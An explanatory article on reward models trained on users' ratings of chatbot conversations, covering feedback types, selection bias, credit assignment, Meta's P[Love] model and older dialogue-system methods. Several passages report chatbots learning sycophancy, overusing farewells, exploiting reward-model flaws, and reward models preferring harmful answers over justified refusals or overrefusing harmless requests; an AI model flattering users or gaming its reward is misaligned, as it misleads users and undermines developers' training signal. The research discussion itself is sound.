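# Reward models trained on user ratings of conversations, and their use for filtering training data and ranking responses

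## What is conversation-level feedback, and what is a reward model?

Conversation-level feedback is a user's judgement of a whole exchange with a chatbot. It can be a score out of five stars, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down when the chat closes, or a yes-or-no answer about whether the chatbot solved the problem. A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes in text from a conversation and outputs a number, which developers use as a stand-in for human judgement of that text. Users rate very little of what a chatbot writes, but a reward model trained on those ratings can score the rest, including responses that no user has seen yet.

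Reward models became standard through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method OpenAI used for ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual process, in which people compare responses, a reward model learns from their choices, and the chatbot is then trained to get higher scores from the reward model. These people are mostly paid annotators, but user ratings can replace or supplement their choices.

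### One conversation, four kinds of feedback

Suppose a customer opens a shop's support chat because their coffee grinder arrived with a cracked lid. The conversation has six turns, each made up of one customer message and the chatbot's response. In the first two turns, the chatbot asks for the order number and finds the order. In the third, the customer asks how long they have to return the grinder, and the chatbot answers 14 days, when the limit is actually 30. In the fourth, the customer objects that the shop's website lists 30 days, but the chatbot repeats its answer. In the fifth, the customer rephrases the question, and the chatbot gives the correct limit and a return label. In the sixth, the customer asks for a courier to collect the parcel, and the chatbot correctly answers that the shop doesn't offer collection. The customer then closes the chat window and clicks the thumbs-down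 in the rating box that appears.

That click is a conversation-level rating, a single label for six responses. Commercial chatbots routinely collect such labels. Quickchat AI's *Conversation Rating* shows the visitor a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down when the chat closes or has been idle for 30 minutes, but also after the chatbot's second message, so some visitors rate the conversation before most of it has happened. Anthropic asks users of its coding tool Claude Code "How is Claude doing this session?" and states that the survey records the rating but no transcript. Ratings stored without transcripts can be used to track satisfaction over time, but not to train a reward model, because training requires pairing each rating with the text it was given for.

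If the customer had also pressed thumbs-up on the fifth response, that would have been a response-level reaction, which applies to a single response. The customer's opinion of that response still depends on the two wrong answers before it, so developers usually store the reaction with the preceding conversation.

The customer also contradicted the chatbot in the fourth turn and asked again in the fifth. The customer never meant these messages as ratings, but developers can treat such behaviour as an implicit signal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's social chatbots, describes a model trained to predict whether the user would write again within ten minutes of a response. That signal would have misled developers in the grinder chat, where the customer kept writing because the answer was wrong. *WildReward* (2026) takes its signal from what users write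 next. It used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from real conversations and found that about 82% were neutral, 17% were negative and almost none were praise.

To produce a preference pair, a hired annotator who took no part in the conversation reads the chat up to the customer's question in the third turn and sees two possible responses, one with 14 days and one with 30. The annotator marks one as better, following the developer's written guidelines. This judgment is relative, and Lambert points out that a model can learn from it even if both responses are wrong. Users can also supply pairs. ChatGPT has sometimes shown its users two responses side by side, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to filter careless choices out of such data.

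### What a reward model takes in and puts out

Most reward models are language models with a modified final layer. They read a finished text and output a single number, rather than probabilities for the next piece of text as an ordinary language model does.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a clear example at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a response and attach a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. The reward model, P[Love], takes in up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message and the chatbot's response, and puts out an estimate of the probability that the user will give that response a heart. This makes it a user-signal model: it predicts what users will do. (Han and colleagues call hearts "implicit" feedback, though a user gives them on purpose.)

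A reward model trained on annotators' preference pairs also gives each response a score, but the score has no natural unit. Only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt is meaningful. A larger difference means an annotator is more likely to prefer the higher-scoring response. A model of conversation-level ratings would take all six turns of the grinder chat as input and output, for example, the probability of a thumbs-down.

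A single score discards a lot of information. For example, it cannot record that the sixth response in the grinder chat was both accurate and unwelcome. Some evidence suggests that this loss is tolerable for ordinary chat. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a factor analysis of human ratings collected on separate criteria. This statistical method looks for common causes behind correlated measurements, and it found a dominant "quality" factor that correlated at 0.95 with people's overall preferences. This evidence is less reassuring when one click covers the chatbot, the courier policy and the cracked lid.

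### How developers normally train a language model

Training starts from a base model, which has learned to continue any passage by training on a very large body of text. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if writing a quiz. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate example responses, and it learns to answer the question.

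Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes its own responses to a set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Nobody has to write example answers at this stage. Later systems followed the approach of InstructGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. According to Lambert, InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples for the imitation stage, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

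A reward model is reliable only on text that resembles what it learned from, and a policy under pressure to raise its score can wander off into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore charge the policy for drifting. The quantity that training pushes up is

score from the reward model − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how differently two models spread their probability over possible responses. It is zero when the models are identical and grows as the policy favours responses that the starting model would rarely write. Developers choose β, which controls how far the policy can move from the starting model to raise its score, with larger values keeping it closer. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still include this penalty. Lambert lists repeated text and sudden switches of language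 among the symptoms of training that has gone too far.

Current training recipes add more stages. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check replaces the reward model, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. Some laboratories also train several specialist models and merge their skills into one. Learning from human preferences matters most for qualities that no program can check, such as tone or whether an explanation helped.

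### Three uses of a score

Developers can use scores to decide what enters a training set. The simplest method is to score past conversations and use the high-scoring ones for supervised fine-tuning. In rejection sampling, the developer generates several new responses to each prompt and trains on the highest-scored ones. Lambert reports that successful implementations have generated 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. Nie and colleagues experimented with reward models for five user signals, but used only two of them, for continuing the conversation and for thumbs-up, to select data for rejection sampling.

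A developer can also use the scores to choose which response a user sees. With best-of-N, the system generates N candidate responses to the customer's question in the third turn, the reward model scores them, and the customer receives the one with the highest score. This method doesn't change the language model, but it requires extra computation on every turn.

A reward model has the most influence when it provides the reward in reinforcement learning, but its errors also matter most there. A data filter can only select from existing text, and best-of-N can only select from N candidates. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes in response to the scores over thousands of updates, so it can learn to exploit any flaw in the reward model. Partly for this reason, Han and colleagues combined P[Love] with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

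### Why developers want ratings from users

RLHF relies on the assumption that annotators, who follow guidelines written by researchers, choose the responses users want. The main argument for user feedback is that this assumption fails once a chatbot serves a very large public with varied goals, as Han and colleagues argue. In the grinder chat, guidelines that favour completeness might lead annotators to prefer a full account of the returns policy, when the customer wanted a label. The argument is plausible, but Han and colleagues provide little direct measurement of the mismatch. They found that hearts correlated positively with annotators' judgements of helpfulness, but when they added P[Love] to the training reward, the scores for helpfulness and safety both fell, and helpfulness fell further as they gave P[Love] more weight. They regard such a trade-off as unavoidable when the amount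 of optimisation is fixed, so it is not clear evidence that users and annotators want different things.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many annotators choose between responses without having a preference. Behavioural scientists have known since the 1960s that people will answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. Similarly, someone paid to compare two messages about a stranger's coffee grinder has to pick one. The grinder's owner has a stake in the answer and can ignore the rating box, though a rating clicked only to dismiss the box doesn't express a preference either.

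Lambert estimates that good annotation costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one. The data in such a contract might arrive in weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard a good part of the early batches. User ratings, by contrast, are a by-product of running the service. They also cover responses from the model now in use, which helps because preference data works best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one.

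User ratings are inexpensive to collect but scarce. Users gave a heart to about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages. At that rate, collecting the 100,000 hearts used to train P[Love] would take about 100 million messages, which is more traffic than most developers will ever have.

The larger worry is the quality of user ratings. Nobody trains users or checks their work, and some of their ratings are unfair. *WildReward* reports that users complained when a chatbot had rightly refused a request. User ratings also come from the same people who wrote the prompts. Lambert describes an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the responses. This risks rewarding sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them. In 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model because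 it flattered users. Both Meta teams kept their annotators. Nie and colleagues found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering, so they made annotators' preferences the main reward and used user signals as a supplement.

### One rating, many responses

Conversation-level ratings are hard to learn from because a single rating, given late, has to be used to score many responses. The customer gave a thumbs-down after six responses. Two were wrong, the fifth solved the problem, and the last was correct but disappointing. Penalising all six equally would penalise the fifth as heavily as the third, which caused the problem. Penalising only the last would teach the chatbot not to admit that the shop has no courier. The customer may also have been angry about the lid from the start, in which case none of the responses caused the rating. Researchers use the term credit assignment for working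 out how much each response contributed to the rating.

The standard training set-up leaves this problem out. Lambert explains that RLHF normally treats one prompt and one response as a complete episode, so the response has no influence on the next prompt. In a real conversation, each response affects what the user writes next, and the customer sent a fourth message only because the third response was wrong. Developers can model a conversation as a longer sequence of decisions, but they usually don't.

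Much of the published work avoids the difficulty by learning from reactions to single responses. P[Love] predicts whether a response will get a heart, given the conversation before it. Nie and colleagues hold the earlier conversation fixed and optimise only the final response, so they don't have to simulate the user. *WildReward* judges a response by the message that follows it, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* cuts each conversation down to the user's first message. Hired annotators also normally compare only the last response in a chat. Results from such systems apply only partly to conversation-level ratings, because these models never learn how the conversation ended. For example, the grinder's owner could sincerely have given the fifth response a thumbs-up and the whole conversation a thumbs-down.

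## What does a user's rating of a conversation measure?

A rating records how one user felt about a conversation when they rated it. Users can only judge what they can check. If the grinder's owner had never seen the shop's website, the wrong answer of 14 days would have looked fine, and the owner might have given it a thumbs-up. Most users give no rating. Those who do rate choose when to do it, and each uses their own standard to turn a feeling into stars or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

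How a developer asks for a rating also affects the answer. In the Alexa Prize, Amazon's contest for voice chatbots, the system asked users at the end of a conversation to rate from 1 to 5 how they felt about speaking with the bot again. This is closer to asking them to predict their own behaviour than to judge the bot's accuracy. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), a language model interviewed people straight after a chat and also asked them for a score. People gave many perfect fives, but the scores that software inferred from their interview answers varied more and included a good number of ones and twos. The software may account for some of the gap.

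### How many users rate

Users put hearts on about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages, which is at the low end of published rates. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 developers who used Cider Chat, Google's coding assistant, for nine weeks. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. These ratings were in about 120 of 6,300 conversations, so 98% of conversations had no ratings.

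Users rate many more conversations when they are asked directly at the end. *Sounding Board* (2018) describes an Alexa Prize chatbot that held 160,210 conversations of three or more turns in one month, and users rated 43% of them. The voice assistant asked for the rating aloud, which is harder to ignore than a small icon beside a paragraph.

Users can also react to a response in their next message. *WildReward* classified follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, as 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. In a sample the researchers read themselves, about 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous response. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that praise was similarly rare in hand-labelled conversations from WildChat and a second collection, LMSYS, while complaints were frequent in later turns. The paper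 also questions how useful such feedback is for training.

Complaints outnumber praise by 17 to 1 in WildChat, but 40% of Sounding Board's ratings were fives and only 23% were ones or twos. The chatbots and their users differ, but so does the way the feedback was collected. Satisfied users usually move on to their next request without saying they were satisfied, so someone has to ask them to find out. The share of positive feedback therefore can't be compared between products that collect it differently.

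### Who rates

Suppose a share *s* of users are satisfied, and dissatisfied users are *k* times as likely to leave a rating. The share of ratings that are positive is then

s / (s + k(1 − s))

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) simulates this situation with about 62.5% of interactions satisfactory and a *k* that varies by topic, up to 10. If *k* is 1, the share of positive ratings matches the share of satisfactory interactions. If *k* is 3, only 36% of ratings are positive, and if *k* is 10, only 14% are. A developer who sees 14% can't tell from the ratings alone whether the chatbot is bad or unhappy users are more likely to leave ratings.

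The same work cites production systems in which users rate some topics 10 to 30 times as often as others. A developer can correct for this by calculating the positive rate within each topic and weighting it by that topic's share of all traffic. This weighting doesn't correct for unhappy users rating more often than happy ones within each topic.

A constant *k* would do little harm in a reward model that ranks responses. Every score would be too low, but the better response would still score higher because the formula increases with *s*. The ranking goes wrong when *k* depends on the response, for example if users complain about refusals but silently tolerate dull answers.

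It is unclear whether unhappy users rate more often than happy ones. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, very good and very bad interactions are probably both over-represented. The paper warns against comparing rates in the rated conversations with rates in general traffic.

*Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* (Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues, 2022) found that contented users were overrepresented among those who gave ratings. The study's experimental Amazon chatbot asked users to rate the conversation from 1 to 5, and 307 of 760 did. It also offered to tell a story about a party that included questions about the user's personality. Of the users who accepted the story, 44% rated the conversation, compared with 32% of those who declined. Those who accepted also gave higher ratings,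 averaging 3.63 compared with 3.00.

The personality questions showed that agreeable people were over-represented among the story-listeners who gave ratings. Each extra point of agreeableness, on a scale from 0 to 2, went with a rating about a third of a star higher. But agreeableness and extraversion together explained only 4.5% of the variation in ratings, and the story used just two questions to measure agreeableness. Sounding Board's much larger data set showed a correlation of 0.20 between extraversion and ratings. These effects are small, so correcting for personality would leave most of the variation unexplained.

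Evidence on age and background is weaker. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users about feedback in May 2023. More than three quarters were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men. The researchers recruited partly through AI and developer forums, so these figures may reflect who uses those forums as much as who rates conversations. They also note that people with limited digital literacy may be underrepresented in feedback data. A wider pool of raters does seem to help. *WildReward* compared training sets of equal size and got better reward models from the sets with ten times as many distinct users.

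### Whether reactions predict that users return

Because this signal is so rare and selective, a developer would want evidence that it tracks something lasting. Han and colleagues tested whether it relates to retention, which they defined as a user still being active 8 to 14 days after first using Meta AI. They measured the proportion of hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down that each user gave on the first day. They then used logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to relate these proportions to the odds of retention, which are the chance that a user stays divided by the chance that the user leaves. The regression controlled for several other differences between users, including how many prompts they wrote on the first day and how often they generated images.

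A heart ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with 1.08 times the odds of retention. The odds ratio was 1.05 for thumbs-up and 0.93 for thumbs-down. These effects are modest. If 30% of users would otherwise stay, an odds ratio of 1.08 corresponds to about 31.6% staying. Ten percentage points is also a very large increase for a reaction that only one message in a thousand receives. Han and colleagues mark all three results as statistically significant but give no confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell whether hearts predict retention better than thumbs-up.

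The regression shows only a correlation, because users chose whether to give hearts. Someone who already enjoys chatbots, or who uses Meta AI for company, may give more hearts and also come back more often, whatever the quality of the responses. Controlling for the number of prompts doesn't remove these differences between users. Han and colleagues later ran an A/B test that randomly assigned users to different versions of the chatbot, but they measured the rate of hearts, not retention. Even if hearts did cause people to return, that wouldn't show that returning was good for them.

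### Where in a conversation users react

Nie and colleagues trained models to predict users' reactions to single responses from Meta's social chatbots. They concluded that four biases made these models unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They describe the biases from experience and don't report how large they are, but the mechanisms are easy to understand.

They call one of them delayed feedback. Users often don't give a thumbs-up to an early clarifying question, but do give one to the concrete answer that comes later. In the grinder chat, the chatbot had to ask for the order number to find the order, but few customers would reward that question. A model trained on thumbs therefore learns to give questions low scores, and Nie and colleagues found that theirs favoured verbose responses over clarifying questions. A shop chatbot trained on such scores might explain the returns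 policy for every product instead of asking which one had arrived broken.

Thumbs-up also cluster at the end of conversations, where flattery and phrases such as "have a good night" are common, so the goodbye gets credit for help that came earlier. Nie and colleagues connect this with the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Han and colleagues noticed that users also often give a heart to close a conversation warmly, and the team's chatbot later learned to say "bye" too often. Their reward model gave high scores to emotional, empathetic farewells and was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones.

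The proportion of positive reactions also varies with the type of conversation, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose that 90% of reactions are positive in role-play and 60% in image generation, with equal numbers of each. A model that recognised only the type of conversation would rank a random positive example above a random negative one 70% of the time, counting ties as half. It would still be useless for choosing between two responses to the same prompt, since both belong to the same type. Outside Meta, OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT*, as quoted by National Review, found that requests for information or advice consistently got better direct feedback than requests to carry out a task. The chatbot may be better at giving advice, or people may judge advice more kindly because its faults take longer to show.

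The last bias, which Nie and colleagues found in their models, is relying too heavily on how satisfied the user already sounded and too little on the response being scored. By the fifth turn of the grinder chat, the customer has objected once and rephrased the question. A model with this bias would predict a poor reaction to whatever came next, including the correct limit and the return label. It would also predict a good reaction to a mistake if the user had sounded happy until then.

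A rating of the whole conversation doesn't depend on which response the user happened to mark. But users normally give it at the end, so a warm or disappointing finish can affect the whole score. The type of conversation and the user's mood also affect it. User reactions still carry some information about quality. In a small study by Nie and colleagues, the models for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation largely agreed with the annotators' preference model about which versions of the chatbot were better.

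### Complaints about correct refusals

A label based on user feedback can mark a correct response as bad, such as when a user complains that a chatbot refused to give them a stranger's home address. *WildReward* provides the clearest measurement of how such labels affect a reward model.

Its training data consist of about 186,000 responses, each labeled with a level of satisfaction inferred from the user's next message. Before training, the researchers used a language model to check whether the chatbot had refused in each negative example and whether the request was harmful. In about 572 cases, roughly 0.3% of the data, the user had complained about a justified refusal, and the researchers corrected those labels.

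The RM-Bench benchmark tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. In its safety-refusal subset, the request is harmful and the refusal is the right choice. A reward model trained without the corrections picked the refusal only 28.5% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the model had learned to prefer the harmful answer. A model trained with the corrections picked the refusal 90.4% of the time, and its scores for chat, mathematics and code differed by about a point.

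The correction also lowered the score on the companion subset, where the request is harmless and the helpful response is right, from 97.0% to 72.0%. The average across the two subsets still rose from 63% to 81%, but the corrected model scored an unnecessary refusal above the helpful response in more than a quarter of the harmless cases. The improvement on safety refusals also depended on a separate step that relabels some neutral examples as positive. When the researchers kept the 572 labels but left out that step, the safety-refusal score dropped to 68.3%. How a reward model scores refusals seems to depend on a small number of examples, so it is easy to change but hard to set precisely.

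Han and colleagues had less success with the same problem. Their heart model penalised valid refusals, because users seldom react warmly to them. Filtering the training data with a lightweight safety classifier barely helped, so they left the data mostly unchanged and relied on a separate safety reward. The difference may arise because correcting a bad example's label adds evidence in favour of refusing, while deleting the example only removes evidence against it.

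Users may also reward a chatbot for complying when it shouldn't. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found slightly higher toxicity in the prompts that led to positive feedback, in both WildChat and LMSYS, though this could have other explanations, such as crude jokes that users liked. If a developer corrects these labels, the label on a refusal shows whether a language model classified the request as harmful, instead of whether the user was satisfied.

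### How much depends on the particular user

People also disagree about ordinary responses. For *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) paid 115 people to plan recipes, gifts, trips and courses of study with a chatbot. After each conversation, the participants scored the individual responses from 1 to 5. Using paid participants largely removes the problem of who chooses to rate. The participants gave 84% of the 8,060 scored responses a 4 or a 5.

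The researchers then tested how well automatic methods could predict the scores given by 90 of these people. Generic judges were language models that were given the task and the conversation but no information about the user. The personalised judge also received a "memory", a summary of how that person had scored conversations on other kinds of task. It covered their average score, what separated a 3 from a 4 or a 4 from a 5 for that person, and the format they liked. In the results below, F1 combines the share of responses that dissatisfied the user that a method caught with the share of its warnings that were right. Both measures have a maximum of 1.

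| Method | Information about the user | Correlation with user's scores | F1 for dissatisfied responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic judge, simple prompt | None | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Generic judge, detailed rubric | None | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Generic judge, rubric learned from examples | None | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Copying the user's score for a similar past response | Past scores | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Judge with user memory | Past scores and preferences | 0.36 | 0.37 |

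Copying an old score tracked users' scores better than any generic judge did, even though it ignores the new response. Much of what is personal about a score therefore seems to be habit, such as how often someone gives fives. The judge's memory also includes these habits, and a final step adjusts its predictions to match the person's past distribution of scores. The table therefore can't show how much of the gain comes from knowing people's tastes. Taste probably plays some part, since the judge with a memory was much better than copying at spotting responses a user disliked.

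Even so, most of the variation in scores remained unexplained. The best correlation, 0.42, corresponds to about 18% of it and came from a stronger language model on a subset of 20 users. The participants were Chinese speakers, many of them students, and all the tasks involved planning, so the explained share could be quite different for a companion chatbot or a coding assistant.

Researchers disagree about how to treat differences between users. *WildReward* treated complaints that reflected personal preference as noise and removed them during a manual check of a test set. Wang and colleagues think an evaluator should predict those preferences. The choice depends on what the reward model is used for. A reward model that has no information about the user can at best learn what its raters like on average. If a strict user gives a 3 and a lenient user gives a 5 to responses of the same quality,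 those ratings may pull the model's scores in opposite directions.

Wang and colleagues also tested their approach on 584 conversations from another data set, URS, in which users rated each conversation as a whole. Correlation with the ratings rose from 0.16 without memory to 0.28 with their best method, but F1 for dissatisfied conversations hardly changed, from 0.515 with a simple prompt to 0.521. They attribute the difficulty of predicting these ratings partly to missing user profiles and partly to the rating itself, which combines the effects of many turns into one number.

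## How is a reward model trained on user ratings?

Training a reward model on user ratings means fitting a function that predicts how a user will rate a conversation. Researchers did this for telephone systems 25 years before ChatGPT. Their work is still useful for conversation-level ratings because they predicted how a whole conversation turned out, while most later systems predict the reaction to a single response.

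### Predicting callers' satisfaction

In the 1990s, spoken dialogue systems answered telephone questions about things like train times. Developers could measure how often a system completed the task and how long the calls took, but they couldn't say which mattered more to callers. In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed using callers' satisfaction ratings to find out. They defined the performance of a dialogue as

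performance = α × N(κ) − [w₁ × N(c₁) + w₂ × N(c₂) + …]

Here κ measures task success by comparing the information that the caller and the system exchanged with what the task required. It is 0 when they match only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they match completely. Each c measures the effort a conversation took, such as the number of utterances or the number used to repair misunderstandings. N puts these quantities on a common scale. The weights α and w come from a linear regression that predicts callers' answers to a satisfaction survey.

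Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data on sixteen callers and two timetable systems. The system that checked every detail with the caller completed the task more often, but its calls averaged 50 utterances, compared with 28 for the other. The regression gave task success a weight of 0.40 and repairs a weight of 0.78, so the faster system scored higher. The two factors explained 92% of the variation in satisfaction, but invented data can't show how well they would explain real callers' satisfaction. They also warned against applying a formula fitted on one system to another.

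Once a developer has the weights, the formula predicts satisfaction without a survey, which makes it an early kind of reward model. Other researchers later used it as the reward for training a dialogue system. The formula's main weakness is that calculating κ requires knowing what the caller wanted, which developers usually know only when they pay people to carry out set tasks. The review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) says that sophisticated chatbots are too complex for the framework to assess well, and that researchers now use it much less.

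### Predicting success without knowing the task

*Learning from Real Users* (Su, Vandyke and colleagues, 2015) replaced the formula with a neural network that didn't need to know the caller's task. The telephone system, at the University of Cambridge, gave callers information on about 150 local restaurants. The network took in the dialogue one turn at a time and, after the last turn, predicted whether the system had provided everything the caller asked for.

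The training data came from simulated callers, programs with randomly chosen goals. Because the researchers knew each goal, they could label every dialogue correctly. They described each turn with 617 numbers, covering what the caller had probably just said, the system's estimate of what the caller wanted, what the system did and how many turns had passed. After training on 18,000 simulated dialogues, the network classified more than 93% of new simulated dialogues correctly.

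The researchers then used the network's predictions to train a policy on calls from paid participants. A dialogue earned 20 points if it succeeded and lost one point for each turn, which encouraged short calls. They compared this policy with one trained by the usual method, which used a dialogue only if the caller's judgement of success agreed with an objective check against the assigned task. The usual method needed about 850 dialogues to obtain 500 usable ones, while training with the network could use every dialogue. In a final test, callers reported success in 89.5% of dialogues with the network-trained policy and 84.9% with the other. The standard errors were about two percentage points each, so it is safest to treat the two policies as about equally good.

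### Asking for a rating only when the prediction is uncertain

Simulated callers take a lot of work to build and only roughly resemble real ones. In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) therefore trained a reward model on callers' own ratings while the policy was learning from the same calls. The rating was a yes-or-no answer to the question "Did you find all the information you were looking for?"

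Dialogues vary in length, so a separate neural network first converted each one into a list of 64 numbers. The researchers had trained this network on 8,565 earlier dialogues, without ratings, to compress each dialogue and reconstruct it from the compressed version.

A Gaussian process, a statistical model that bases its prediction on the ratings of similar dialogues, then estimated the probability that the dialogue had succeeded. The estimate stays close to 50% if there are few similar dialogues. The model also includes a noise term because some ratings may be careless, so one odd rating among many similar dialogues has little effect.

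The system asked the caller for a rating only if the estimated probability of success was between 15% and 85%. It began by asking after every dialogue and narrowed to this range over the first 50. Each new rating updated the Gaussian process. When the system didn't ask, the prediction determined whether the policy received the 20 points.

The researchers compared four ways of calculating the reward. They trained three policies with each, using callers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks.

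| Basis of the reward | Success reported by callers, dialogues 400–500 | Success reported by callers, dialogues 500–850 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's rating, used only if it matched the objective check | 85.0% | Not run |
| Network trained on simulated callers | 89.0% | Not run |
| Caller's rating after every dialogue | 90.7% | 87.1% |
| Gaussian process, with ratings only when uncertain | 91.7% | 90.9% |

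The last three methods didn't differ significantly between dialogues 400 and 500. In the longer run, the Gaussian process did significantly better than using every rating directly. Su and colleagues think this is because the noise term reduced the effect of inconsistent ratings. That is plausible, since paid callers sometimes forgot part of their task and still reported success, but the experiment didn't test the noise term separately from the selective requests for ratings.

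Across the three policies, the system asked for a rating after only 454 of 2,550 dialogues, or 18%. In the other 2,096, its predictions matched the callers' verdicts about 95% of the time, but always predicting success would have matched them 90% of the time. The Gaussian process identified only 52% of the 204 failures, and the policy was rewarded for the rest as if they had succeeded. Failures became harder to detect as the policy improved, because there were fewer to learn from.

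### Training P[Love] on hearts

Modern reward models learn directly from the text, so developers no longer have to describe each turn with hand-chosen numbers. One example is P[Love], which Han and colleagues at Meta built to predict whether a user will react to a response with a heart. Building it took four main steps.

The team first chose a user signal to train on. They recommend one that is plentiful, correlates with long-term satisfaction and is clearly positive or negative, but say the choice often starts with "vibes". They then turned logged responses into training examples. Each example pairs a response and up to ten turns of conversation history with a label, which is 1 if the user gave the response a heart and 0 otherwise. A label of 0 is only weak evidence that a response was bad, because users give no heart to the great majority of responses they like.

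The third step was to balance the data. Only 0.1% of messages had hearts, so a model could keep its average error very small by always predicting almost no chance of a heart. The team raised the share of hearts to 10%, or 100,000 hearts in a training set of one million examples.

Finally, they replaced the output layer of Llama 3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Meta, with a classification head that outputs a single number *u*. The sigmoid function, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)), converts *u* into a probability *p* between 0 and 1.

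Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, which is a measure of how wrong its predictions are. For yes-or-no labels, the usual choice is binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[s × log(p) + (1 − s) × log(1 − p)]

The label *s* is 1 for a heart and 0 for no heart, so only one of the two terms contributes to the loss for each example. If a response received a heart, the loss is 0.22 when the model predicted a probability of 0.8 and 2.30 when it predicted 0.1. Confident mistakes therefore produce a large loss, and the average loss is lowest when the model predicts the true frequency of hearts among similar examples.

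Nie and colleagues used the same loss for Meta's social chatbots. They trained a separate model for most of the signals they tried, including thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether the user continued the conversation. They tried language models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and mostly used the smaller one, which was sufficient to fit the signals. They used the larger one for annotators' preferences. User reactions depend heavily on things that aren't in the text, such as whether someone is in a hurry, so a larger model may have little more to learn from them.

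The same loss would work for conversation-level ratings, with the final thumbs-up or thumbs-down as the label.

### Correcting for the extra hearts

Raising the share of hearts to 10% makes the model's probabilities too high for ordinary traffic. A developer can correct them using odds, which are the probability of a heart divided by the probability of no heart:

true odds = model's odds × (odds of a heart in real traffic ÷ odds of a heart in the training data)

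Suppose P[Love] gives a response a score of 0.5, so the model's odds are 1. The odds of a heart are 0.001 / 0.999 in real traffic and 0.1 / 0.9 in the training data, which is about 111 times higher. Dividing the model's odds by 111 gives true odds of 1 / 111, or a probability of about 0.9%. This correction assumes that the team changed only the share of hearts and otherwise sampled both groups at random.

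The difference matters when a developer sets a threshold. A developer who keeps only responses scoring above 0.5 might expect users to give most of them a heart, but a response at the threshold has less than a 1% chance of getting one. Uncorrected scores also look far too high compared with observed rates. In one of Han and colleagues' experiments, the baseline chatbot's average P[Love] score was 0.022, while users gave hearts to about 0.1% of its responses. Oversampling may not explain the whole gap, because the scores came from a fixed set of prompts rather than the live test.

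The correction doesn't change how individual responses rank, because a higher uncorrected score always becomes a higher corrected score. It can change how chatbots rank by average score. Suppose one chatbot's two responses both score 0.5, while another's score 0.1 and 0.8. The first chatbot has the higher average, 0.5 compared with 0.45. After correction, its expected rate of hearts is 0.9%, while the second chatbot's is 1.8%, because the correction shrinks low scores by a larger factor than high ones. A developer who wants to predict which chatbot will receive more hearts should correct each score before averaging.

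### Learning from preference pairs

Annotators' comparisons need a different loss, because their labels don't say whether either response was good. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

probability that the chosen response wins = σ(score of chosen − score of rejected)

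loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected)

In the grinder chat, suppose the reward model gives a score of 1.2 to the correct answer of 30 days and 0.2 to the wrong answer of 14 days. The difference is 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that an annotator will prefer the correct answer, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31.

The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so training does nothing to keep scores comparable between prompts. Nie and colleagues had this problem when looking for prompts that their chatbot handled badly. Picking the prompts with the lowest average scores produced four times too many role-play and romantic conversations, because long conversations got systematically lower scores. They instead picked prompts where the scores of several responses varied widely, which depends only on comparisons within a prompt.

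They also trained a second type of preference model, with a binary cross-entropy loss, to predict which of two responses is better when given both at once. This type can compare the two texts directly but doesn't score either one individually. They used the separate scores from the first type in reinforcement learning and both types for evaluation.

### Why unpaired labels are harder to learn from

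User ratings are usually unpaired, meaning that users rate a response without seeing an alternative response to the same request. For example, one user might give a heart to a poem while another gives no heart to a tax calculation. Training has to separate the effect of the responses on these ratings from the effects of the users, the requests and the earlier conversation.

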